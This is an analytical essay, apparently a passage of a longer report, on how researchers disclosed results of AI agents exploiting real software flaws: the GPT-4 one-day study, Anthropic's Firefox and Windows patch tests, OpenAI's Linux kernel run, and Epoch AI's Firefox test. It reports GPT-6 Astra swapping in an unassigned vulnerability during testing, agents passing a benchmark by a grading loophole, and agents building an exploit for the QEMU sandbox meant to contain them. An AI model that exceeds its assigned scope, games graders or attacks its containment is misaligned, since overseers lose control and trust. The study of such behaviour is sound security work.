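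Those who favour delay mostly want to give people time to do their work. CERT/CC argues that even a 45-day deadline is hard for a large organisation to meet, that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help, and that needlessly announcing a flaw may harm the public when there is no sign of attacks. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

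For a tester, the main disagreement is between Project Zero and Anthropic over the period after a fix. If attackers can turn any patch into an exploit almost at once, as Silvanovich assumes, a tester protects few people by withholding an exploit. But Rapid7's count suggests that attackers leave most new flaws unused, and a published exploit might lead them to use a flaw they would otherwise have ignored.

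A tester could also publish the scores and give the exploits only to maintainers and security companies that can use them. This would follow the OpenAI procedure's principle of giving each participant what its job requires. Defenders would get the exploits early, though each additional recipient would add to the risk of a leak.

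## The 2024 GPT-4 study, which named its targets and withheld its prompt

In April 2024, four computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit most of a small set of one-day vulnerabilities. Their paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024), named every flaw they had used but withheld the agent's prompt.

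The study is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do. On a later benchmark from the same group, published success rates rose from 12.5% at best in March 2025 to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to figures collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026). The study is still useful as an early example of testers deciding what to publish about attacks on very recent flaws.

### The test and its results

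The researchers collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from a 2017 academic paper. The affected products included WordPress plugins, a ticket-booking system, a Python package and a widely used program for running containers. Eight were rated high or critical in severity, and 11 had become public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023. The researchers ran the vulnerable software in an isolated sandbox.

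The agent was simple. A 91-line program connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code. The agent could also retrieve the flaw's CVE description. Its prompt was 1,056 tokens long, or very roughly 800 words, and encouraged it to be creative, keep going and try different approaches.

The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts, including nine of the 11 newer flaws and all four older ones. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time. One of the two flaws it failed to exploit was in a web application whose menus it couldn't navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which the researchers thought might have confused it. Without the CVE description, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%).

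GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also exploited none, but this comparison is less informative because the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and the scanners are not built to carry out attacks by themselves.

An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. Half an hour looks optimistic, since members of the group spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw when they built their later benchmark. However, that time included setting up the vulnerable software, which the agent never had to do.

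The press overstated these results, which came from only 15 flaws. Dark Reading reported in *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) that such agents could exploit most public vulnerabilities. The researchers had excluded closed-source software and every flaw they could not reproduce, so their set probably leaned towards flaws that are easy to exploit.

### What the paper gave away

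When the paper appeared on 11 April 2024, the 11 newer flaws had been public for between 24 and 71 days, and four of them for 30 days or less. The agent had attacked them before that date. If users installed the fixes at a constant rate, with the 107-day median from Moody's, about 86% of affected systems would still have had the newest flaw on the day of publication, and about 63% would still have had the oldest of the 11. The real figures for these products could be quite different, but many users had probably not patched.

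The paper lists the CVE number, publication date and severity rating of each catalogued flaw, and the average number of steps the agent took on each of the 15. It also names the two flaws the agent failed to exploit, so a reader can tell which 13 it exploited. It outlines one of the attacks but does not include the exploits, the transcripts, the agent's code or the full prompt.

Fang and colleagues showed their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompt publicly. They offered it on request but didn't state who would qualify. They defended withholding it by noting that other papers on security and advanced AI models also leave out details for ethical reasons. In their ethics statement, they discussed only the prompt, and they gave no separate reason for leaving out the code and transcripts.

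Two months earlier, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), the group had tested a similar agent on websites they had built themselves. They likewise withheld its prompt, along with the hacking guides it had read.

### What withholding the prompt protected

The prompt contained general advice on how to approach an attack, so withholding it did little to protect users of these products. It mainly made the agent harder to rebuild and use on other flaws.

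Some evidence suggests that the prompt mattered. The agent in the February study hacked 11 of 15 test websites. When the researchers replaced its detailed prompt with a plainer one, it failed all the hard tasks and most of the medium ones. With neither the detailed prompt nor the hacking guides, its success rate fell from 73% to 13%. In the April paper, Fang and colleagues also suggest that prompting largely explains why their agents did better than one tested by Google DeepMind. They add that the difference is hard to understand because the other team had not released the details of its agent. Fang and colleagues withheld their own prompt, so anyone comparing another agent with theirs would have the same problem.

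An attacker could have written a similar prompt without much trouble, because the paper describes what the prompt encouraged the agent to do, names the software framework and lists the tools. At $3.52 per attempt, 100 trial runs would have cost about $350. Keeping the prompt private may have put off people with little patience or skill, but it would hardly have stopped a competent criminal.

OpenAI's control over GPT-4 was probably a bigger obstacle. Every open-source model in the study had failed, so an attacker who wanted these results needed GPT-4, where OpenAI could monitor use and cut off access. The Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* reports that Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, suggested going further by offering a limited model to the public and a separate one to authorised developers.

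Leaving out the transcripts protected users more directly. They would have shown successful attacks on 13 named flaws, nine of them no more than 71 days old. A published transcript would have given attackers an exploit for any of those flaws that didn't already have a public one.

The researchers could also have left out the names of the newer flaws for a few months without changing their results. Attackers could learn from the list which new vulnerabilities a cheap agent could exploit. Outsiders could also use it to look those vulnerabilities up, which was the only way they could check the study.

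### Rohlf's criticism

The security researcher Chris Rohlf had already criticised the February study in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024). Ten days after the later paper appeared, he reported in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) that he had found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long, and the flaws' entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to them. Since the agent had web search, Rohlf concluded that it had probably found and used these exploits rather than writing its own.

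Rohlf also gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw. The model failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. This is weak evidence because the test covered only one flaw and he does not mention giving the model a vulnerable system to experiment on.

TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* lends him some support. It reports that GPT-4 needed the full CVE description and further information from its links. But the article mistakenly calls the flaws zero-days, so it may be unreliable on the details.

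The study's results fit either account. GPT-4 could not have memorised solutions to the 11 newer flaws, but it could have looked them up. The weaker models may have failed because they were bad at using tools, as Fang and colleagues suspected. An agent needs that skill whether it writes its own exploit or gets someone else's working. Without the description, the success rate may have dropped to 7% because the agent could not find the flaw by itself, or because it no longer knew what to search for.

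For a company worried about being hacked, the distinction matters less than Rohlf implies. Criminals can search the web too, and an agent that finds a public exploit and gets it working for under $9 saves them effort. The distinction matters much more for the researchers' suggestion that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability" to exploit vulnerabilities, because a high score that came mostly from public exploits would be weak evidence that the model could write one.

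Rohlf also objected to the secrecy, pointing out that nobody could verify the results without the code, the prompt or the model's outputs. He argued that releasing the material would put no one at risk, that people should assume attackers already have similar tools, and that secrecy mostly deprives defenders of information.

How far Rohlf is right about the risk depends on his other criticism. If the agent only reused public exploits, its transcripts would have given attackers little new information. If it wrote its own, Fang and colleagues were right about its abilities and had a better reason to keep the transcripts private. Rohlf reported no public exploit for four of the flaws, so he could not be sure that a release would be harmless.

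The researchers could have settled much of this by counting the successful runs in which the agent opened a page containing an exploit. The count would not have helped an attacker, and the later *MobileCybench* audit shows that testers can publish one like it.

Outsiders can't resolve smaller puzzles in the paper either. Fang and colleagues write that, without the CVE description, the agent correctly identified 55.6% of the post-cutoff flaws. No whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, but five out of nine does, so they may have counted only the post-cutoff flaws that the agent could exploit when it had the description.

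The researchers do not appear to have answered Rohlf directly. Three days before his post, Kang had told Dark Reading that the agent did not "unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do", a more modest claim than the paper's. Rohlf's wider view was that there was little evidence of language models exploiting complex or novel flaws. That was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds, because Anthropic has reported models building working exploits from recent patches.

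### What the group released afterwards

The group's next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, came closer to an answer. It first appeared in June 2024 and was published at a conference in March 2026 (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026). It tests a planning agent that directs several specialist agents, such as one for attacking databases. The flaws were all public, but the researchers call them zero-days because the agents received no description of them. This time the researchers checked by hand that the agents did not search for the flaws online.

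The first version reported a 53% success rate on 15 flaws, according to *AutoPentest* (2025), and the published version reports 42% on 14. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the one-day agent from the April 2024 study, which received descriptions of the flaws and the locations of the vulnerable pages. The team's 42% was within a factor of 1.8 of that agent's success rate, which puts the older agent at roughly 75%.

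This is the closest thing to a replication, and it suggests that the original score was not a fluke. It does not settle the argument with Rohlf, because the same group ran it, four of the flaws were also in the original set, and the statement about searching describes the new agents rather than the old one.

The paper names all 14 flaws and describes, attempt by attempt, a successful run against one product. It omits the code and prompts because OpenAI had asked the group to keep its agents confidential. By March 2026 the flaws were about two years old and models far stronger than GPT-4 were available, so concern about users of those 14 products can hardly explain the continued secrecy.

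Other researchers therefore still can't rerun these agents. A comparison table in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which its authors updated after the studies came out, marks all three of the group's agent papers as lacking public code and prompts. Even so, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% figure in a summary that does not mention web search.

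The group was much more open with its benchmark. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 critical flaws in web applications, all from May and June 2024. The group released it in March 2025, at least nine months after the flaws became public. At the same constant patching rate as before, at most about 16% of affected systems would still have been unpatched by then, though a long tail of organisations that patch slowly would raise that figure.

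| | GPT-4 study | *Teams of LLM Agents* | *CVE-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the flaws at publication | 24 to 71 days for 11 of the 15 | About two years | 9 to 11 months |
| Names of the flaws | Public, with one from an academic paper | Public | Public |
| Prompts | On request | Withheld | Task prompts public |
| Exploits | Not released | Not released | One public, the rest on request |
| Reason for withholding | Ethics and OpenAI's request | Preventing misuse and OpenAI's request | Contamination |

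The release includes the vulnerable test systems, the programs that grade the attacks and the task prompts. In the one-day version, a prompt contains little more than the CVE description, the goals that count as success and a few rules. The paper also prints the instructions for two agents based on publicly available frameworks, but only outlines its own team of specialist agents.

The group wrote a working exploit for each of the 40 flaws and has published one, in July 2025, as an example. The others stay private to prevent contamination, according to uiuc-kang-lab's *CVE-Bench* repository, which does not mention any danger to people who have yet to patch.

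Agents did far worse on this benchmark than the 2024 agent had done on its 15 flaws. Even with the descriptions and the newer GPT-4o, they exploited at most 25% of the flaws, and Zhu and colleagues elsewhere give the figure as 13%. The gap suggests that easy targets, public exploits or both contributed a good deal to the original 87%, but it doesn't prove Rohlf right, because the two studies used different agents and different flaws.

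The public grading programs also made mistakes easier to find. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post on Kang's blog, reports that some agents had passed a test by contacting a server directly instead of making the target website do it. Closing this loophole affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. The researchers in the 2024 study had judged every attack by hand, and without the transcripts nobody else could look for such errors.

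## Anthropic's 2026 tests on Firefox and Windows patches

Two years after the GPT-4 study, Anthropic ran a similar test with much stronger models and was more cautious in choosing which software flaws to use. Xiao and colleagues at the company gave Claude models recent security patches for Firefox and Windows and counted how many the models could turn into exploits. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, built exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws and 8 of 21 Windows flaws. Anthropic published these counts on 8 June 2026 without identifying the flaws.

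Attackers used to need weeks for this work. WannaCry, malware that spread through Windows computers worldwide in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

### Firefox

All 18 flaws were in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the JavaScript in web pages. Real attacks on browsers most often start there. Mozilla shipped 15 of the fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 on 24 March. The researchers used only flaws whose fixes had been public in Mozilla's source code for at least 90 days.

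The agent worked in an isolated Linux environment with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the patch, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two copies of the JavaScript engine, from before and after the fix. It did not get Mozilla's advisory or the restricted entry in the bug tracker. The researchers removed the regression test from the patch, a short program that checks that a flaw has not come back. Such a test can be close to a proof of concept, so an attacker with the complete patch might have an easier job than the agent did.

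Six models had three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 14 of the 18, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model, produced PoCs for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for two. The researchers then gave three models 50 attempts per flaw to measure their reliability. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

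To build exploits, each model started from its own fastest PoC and again had three attempts. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should never reach, and if it failed against the repaired engine. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none.

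The fix for the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited fastest appeared in Mozilla's source code 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. An attacker with the same model who started at once could have had an exploit for the engine more than two weeks before ordinary users could get the fixed version. Nobody did this in the test, which took place months later. The delay was typical, as the median for the 18 patches was 19 days.

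### Windows

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so an attacker has to compare the compiled files from before and after a patch. Xiao and colleagues gave the agent both versions, a rough reconstruction of the old source code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public advisory. An attacker could assemble all of this on the day Microsoft released the patch.

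Microsoft disclosed the 21 Windows kernel flaws in January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the test. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The agent attacked a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows Server 2025, from an ordinary account and with no network access. An automatic grader ran each submission on a machine that the agent had never touched. A language model also read the transcript and reran the exploit to catch cheating and make sure the agent had used the assigned flaw.

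Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to cause a crash within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees, or roughly $120 per proof of concept. It used eight of them to take full control of the machine, which cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

The public models did nearly as well at causing crashes. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows with 15 of the flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did so with 13. None of them gained full control. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts, building most of the necessary parts but failing to combine them.

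| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox PoCs, out of 18 flaws | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows PoCs, out of 21 flaws | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Microsoft's advisories estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Of the 21 flaws, Microsoft had rated 14 "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview made PoCs for 13 of those and for five of the other seven, so it did at least as well on the low-rated flaws. The 13 PoCs don't prove the ratings wrong, because a crash is not an exploit, but the model also took full control through one flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Many organisations use such ratings to decide what to patch first, so more systems may still have a low-rated flaw, and a tester can't assume that an exploit for it is safer to release.

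### What the speeds and prices leave out

Xiao and colleagues' results support a somewhat weaker claim than their conclusion that a single person can now turn a month of patches into working exploits in one afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise.

The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. An attacker could finish in an afternoon only by working on all the flaws at once, and even then the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. Mythos Preview also failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each set. The success rates are imprecise because there were so few flaws, with 95% confidence intervals of about 25% to 66% for the Firefox exploits and 21% to 59% for the Windows ones.

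Specialists had also built the test environment, and the public could not use Mythos Preview. The researchers turned off the safeguards on the public models, so an ordinary customer would have found even those models' weaker results harder to repeat.

The exploits were also only parts of a full attack. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox that limits what a compromised page can do, so an attacker who had taken over the JavaScript engine would normally need another flaw to escape. The Windows exploits need an account on the machine. But attackers can combine the two kinds, entering through the browser and then using a kernel flaw to take over the computer. A store containing both sets would therefore be more valuable to a thief than either set alone.

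### How much the 90-day rule protected

Xiao and colleagues give no reason for the 90-day rule, but it reduces the danger. Because it governs which flaws enter the test, it helps even if someone steals the results or the agent escapes. A rule that only delays publication would not help in either case. The 90-day wait is also twice as long as the 45 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy sets between a fix and publishing the full details, for reports made before 2027.

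The 90 days start when the fix appears in the source code, but users can't install it until Mozilla releases it. If the release comes 19 days later, users have had only 71 days to update when the 90 days end. By the time the study came out, Firefox 148 had been available for 104 days and Firefox 149 for 76. This was probably enough for a browser that downloads its own updates, but it would be much less adequate for software that people update by hand. At a constant patching rate with Moody's 107-day median, about 56% of systems would still be unpatched on day 90. If a supplier takes more than 90 days to ship a fix, the rule would allow a test before any user could install it.

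The researchers mention no such rule for Windows. If Microsoft fixed the flaws on its regular monthly release days, 13 January and 10 February, users had 118 to 146 days to install the patches before the study was published on 8 June. That date would fit a 90-day rule, because the March patches were 90 days old that day. By the same constant-rate estimate, 39% to 47% of systems would still have been unpatched at publication, although computers enrolled in Windows Autopatch should have had the fixes months earlier.

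### Isolation and secrecy

Without network access, the agent in these tests could not look up other people's exploits, which avoids the main objection to the GPT-4 study. It also could not easily reach a real target. This isolation depends on correct configuration, which was missing in the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in September.

Testing the JavaScript engine by itself also limited the danger, because an exploit for the standalone engine needs more work before it can attack a Firefox user. The researchers chose this setup for a different reason, to keep checking the exploits simple and reliable. This limit didn't apply to the Windows exploits, which worked on the same version of Windows that real servers ran.

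Xiao and colleagues published success counts, times and costs, but no exploits, transcripts or CVE numbers. Their charts rank the flaws by how quickly a model solved them, without identifying any. A reader could use the release dates and Mozilla's advisories to list candidates for the Firefox flaws, but could not tell which eight Mythos Preview had exploited. Attackers could learn from the GPT-4 study which flaws that model had exploited.

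The secrecy makes Anthropic's results hard to check. Outsiders can't tell whether the chosen flaws were unusually easy or look for mistakes in the grading. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the CVE numbers once few vulnerable systems remain, so that others could repeat the test with their own models. By comparison, the security company Irregular, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, explicitly explains in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it describes the flaws the model found only in general terms because some may still be present in systems in use.

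The study also doesn't mention notifying Mozilla or Microsoft. Both companies already knew about the flaws, and Anthropic may have contacted them privately, but the exploits could still have been useful to them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a later model to show that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than previously reported. Microsoft could obviously have used the exploit that contradicted its own rating.

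### What waiting costs

A waiting period removes the newest flaws from a test, and those are the ones a model is least likely to have seen in training. The period from which a tester can still take fixes is

usable period = (test date − knowledge cutoff) − waiting period.

If a model's knowledge cutoff is 31 December and the test takes place on 1 June, the two dates are 152 days apart. A 90-day wait rules out every fix published after 3 March, which leaves only fixes from the first 62 days after the cutoff. If the cutoff is within 90 days of the test, none remain.

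| Knowledge cutoff, for a test on 1 June | No wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 152 days | 122 days | 62 days |
| 31 January | 121 days | 91 days | 31 days |
| 31 March | 62 days | 32 days | None |

The lost days soon make the results less precise. Anthropic's Windows set contained 21 flaws from two months of patches, so a 31-day period might supply about ten. If a model exploited four of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 69%, which is too wide to tell most models apart.

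A 90-day rule would have removed all 11 post-cutoff flaws from the GPT-4 study and left only the four that the model might have seen in training.

Filling the gap with older flaws is risky. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then remembered a different known one and used it to run its own code. OpenAI then built an internal benchmark from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's cutoff. During testing on that benchmark, Astra also discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it is reporting to the maintainers.

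Anthropic seems to have avoided most of this drawback. Xiao and colleagues state only that the Windows flaws came after the models' training cutoffs, but the same is probably true of most of the Firefox flaws. With a median release lag of 19 days, at least half of the fixes became public on or after 5 February, and the models' cutoffs must have been earlier than that for the Windows flaws to come after them. Anthropic could do this because its models' training data ended at least about five months before the study. A developer whose model has more recent data would have to postpone the test, and each month's delay would add only one month of usable fixes. Developers who want to know how dangerous a model is before releasing it may not have time to wait.

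Testers could instead run the test immediately and wait only before publishing. In the example above, this would make all 152 days of fixes available for testing. Readers of the results would learn nothing useful until most people had patched, but testers would be storing exploits for flaws that almost everyone still had. Whether this is reasonable depends on how well they can guard the exploits and contain the agent. Another compromise is to wait until most users have the update, as Mozilla does before opening its bug tracker entries.

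### OpenAI's Linux kernel exploits

OpenAI has since produced far more exploits than Anthropic did, but its agents looked for flaws instead of studying patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a system of agents that searches the Linux kernel for flaws, tries to exploit them and writes patches. In one run, it confirmed 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer and generated a patch for each. The model usage cost $1.2 million.

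OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model, the next day. According to Bot Mutiny, the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, exploited 166 in the same setup. "Reproduced" here means that the agents confirmed flaws the system had found, whereas Anthropic's agents started from known flaws.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents cost about $1,280 per exploited flaw. This is less than the $2,000 Mythos Preview needed for each Windows exploit, even though OpenAI's agents also had to find the flaws. However, OpenAI's agents could read the kernel's source code and drop a difficult flaw for another, while Anthropic's agents had a fixed list and no source code for Windows. The lower cost therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's model was better.

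A search like this avoids contamination to the extent that the flaws are unknown, and it needs no waiting period after a fix. But it leaves the tester with exploits for unpatched flaws. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of these flaws were being publicly discussed, which would have given attackers a starting point.

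In June, OpenAI had reported an earlier search of the kernel that produced 24 such exploits. It said it would withhold how exploits worked during disclosure and publish detailed technical reports as fixes landed and disclosures concluded. It did not promise to wait until users had installed the fixes. Anthropic's 90-day rule is stricter on this point, at least for choosing which flaws to use in a test.

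How OpenAI stores the exploits matters even more because there are so many. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language news report, notes that hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for one such exploit. At those prices, the 948 would be worth between $19 million and $66 million. A buyer would pay much less for the whole collection, especially as patches came out, but it would still be an attractive target. The July incident with the shared file store had already shown that OpenAI's storage was not always secure.

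The exploits worked on ordinary versions of Linux with the usual defences switched on. On the more restricted system that Google uses for its kernel-hacking competition, 21 of them gave full control, according to OpenNET. That is far fewer than 948 but close to the 26 that all the contestants together had demonstrated there in 2026. The agents also developed at least ten new techniques for exploiting the kernel or getting past its defences. Attackers could use such techniques on other flaws, so the techniques may remain dangerous after everyone has installed the 948 patches.

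OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The kernel project shows that testers also need another barrier outside the virtual machine. The agents tried out their exploits on virtual machines, some of which ran on QEMU, a program that simulates a computer and isolates whatever runs inside it. OpenNET reports that one agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept crashing, that the agent traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, and that another agent then built an exploit for that flaw. OpenNET attributes the work to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber rather than GPT-6 Cyber, so it is unclear which model was involved. OpenNET does not report an escape, but the agents had been working on flaws in Linux and ended up with an exploit for the software meant to contain them.

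## Epoch AI's test on current versions of Firefox

Anthropic used only Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test with no waiting period. It gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recent versions of Firefox and security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to an attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

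A victim only had to open the page. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Firefox has about 200 million users, and until 27 October even those who had installed every update were exposed.

### What the model received and what it cost

The six versions ran from 156.0 to 158.0.1, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news article on Epoch's full report. For each version, the researchers gave GLM 5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of release, and told it to look for fixes that the version did not yet contain. Without further help, it picked out the security fixes, chose which flaws to use and decided how to combine them. Mozilla had described these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the result supports Google Project Zero's doubts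 about quiet fixes.

Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. A successful attack on one version cost about $1,000 in computing. In total, Epoch spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker's costs would probably fall between those two figures, because an attacker would also have to experiment but would not need to reconstruct what was public on a particular day.

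Six successes out of six do not mean that the model could exploit most fixes. Anthropic assigned its models one flaw at a time, whereas Epoch let GLM 5.3 choose, and a release can contain a great many fixes. Firefox 159 had 167 security patches, as Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports. If a model can exploit each fix with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least one usable flaw among *n* fixes is

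1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model had an independent 1% chance of success on each of 167 fixes, it would have about an 81% chance of succeeding on at least one. Real fixes differ too much for this to be a forecast, and some of the 167 may have become public only on the day of release. Still, a model that fails on nearly every patch could successfully attack most releases.

The six versions also share most of their code, so they are not independent tests. Even if they were independent, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval).

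Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might have worked. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release. But the failure shows that the Firefox result doesn't necessarily carry over to other products, even another open-source browser.

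### Why Epoch used such recent versions

Epoch wanted to know whether an attacker with limited resources could compromise people who keep their browser up to date. Such an attack must exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed, or one whose fix Mozilla has published but not shipped. A tester can simulate this with an old version of Firefox, but there were two good reasons to use a recent one.

GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, so its training data might have included fixes from earlier that year but could not have included changes Mozilla made after the model's release. Mozilla also sped up its releases in September. A test on older versions would have exaggerated the danger by giving the model fixes that took longer to reach users than fixes do now.

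These reasons explain the choice of versions better than they explain the timing. The model received only the information available when each version came out, so Epoch could have saved that information and run the same test months later. Waiting 90 days after Firefox 159 would have moved the test to 25 January 2027, when the exploits would have threatened far fewer people, though the results would have described a model about five months old.

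The test uncovered a flaw that Mozilla had not fixed. Waiting would also have delayed Epoch's report of that flaw by three months.

### The unpublished flaw

In one attempt, GLM 5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the target file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until opening the page was enough to read the file.

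Ament and colleagues write that every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a published fix with a separate, unpublished one. KIberblick adds that the model rediscovered the unpublished flaw on its own in each attempt. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian summary, says the unpublished flaw allowed an escape from the isolated process that displays web pages. The Russian summary applies this to all six versions, but Epoch's own summary makes the claim only for "the most recent", without giving a number.

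A test of one-days had therefore probably produced a zero-day. KIberblick calls the flaw previously unknown. "Unpublished" is a slightly weaker claim, since Mozilla could have known about the flaw privately. Users had no fix in either case. A rule about the age of the fixes would not have prevented this by itself, because an agent that can attack a whole browser may use any flaw it finds. This was less likely in Anthropic's Firefox test, because its agents attacked only the JavaScript engine.

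The extra flaw also makes Epoch's result harder to interpret. If GLM 5.3 could find a way out of the sandbox without a patch to guide it, it might sometimes find the memory bug without one too. Epoch could have checked this by running the model on the same versions without the unshipped fixes, but its summary reports no such comparison. The experiment shows that the model could attack an up-to-date browser when it had the fixes, but not how much they contributed to its success.

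The most recent attacks all relied on the same flaw, so repairing it may have disabled all of them. According to KIberblick, Epoch thinks the repair made attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but whether similar ones work on Firefox 159 is still unknown. The price of $1,000 may therefore apply only to a few weeks when Firefox happened to contain a flaw that this model could find reliably.

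Epoch's use of a model running on another company's computers created another risk. Ament and colleagues give their spending as API costs, the fees for such use, and say they triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider, including Z.ai. Although the test environment was offline, those providers presumably processed text describing how to attack the current version of Firefox before Mozilla had fixed it. A tester can avoid this by running an open-weight model on hardware the tester controls, though a model of this size needs expensive machines.

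### From Mozilla's fix to publication

Epoch told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw before releasing its results. Its summary doesn't say when.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM 5.3 and delays releasing the weights |
| Later in August | Z.ai releases the weights |
| 17 September to 26 October | Period covered by the six tested versions |
| Before 27 October | Epoch reports the unpublished flaw to Mozilla |
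| 27 October | Mozilla fixes the flaw in Firefox 159.0 |
| 29 October | Epoch publishes its full report |
| 30 October | Epoch publishes a shorter summary |

If Epoch began using GLM 5.3 no earlier than the day the model was announced, Mozilla had at most 74 days to fix the flaw, fewer than the 90 days many finders allow. Mozilla fixed it within that time. Epoch therefore followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure by publishing after the fix, but it did so unusually soon.

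Neither Epoch's summary nor Braun and Kerschbaumer's 2 November newsletter for Mozilla gives the number of people who had installed Firefox 159 by the 29th. Firefox downloads updates automatically, so the share may have been high. But with 200 million users, even 80% adoption would have left 40 million people on the version that Epoch had shown an attacker could compromise cheaply, or on an older one. Mozilla itself ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

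Epoch's summary gives much less information than a detailed bug report would. It names the model and gives the costs, the times and a general account of one attack, but no exploit code, transcripts, prompts or CVE numbers. KIberblick's account of the full report adds the version numbers and more about the setup, but nothing that identifies the flaws.

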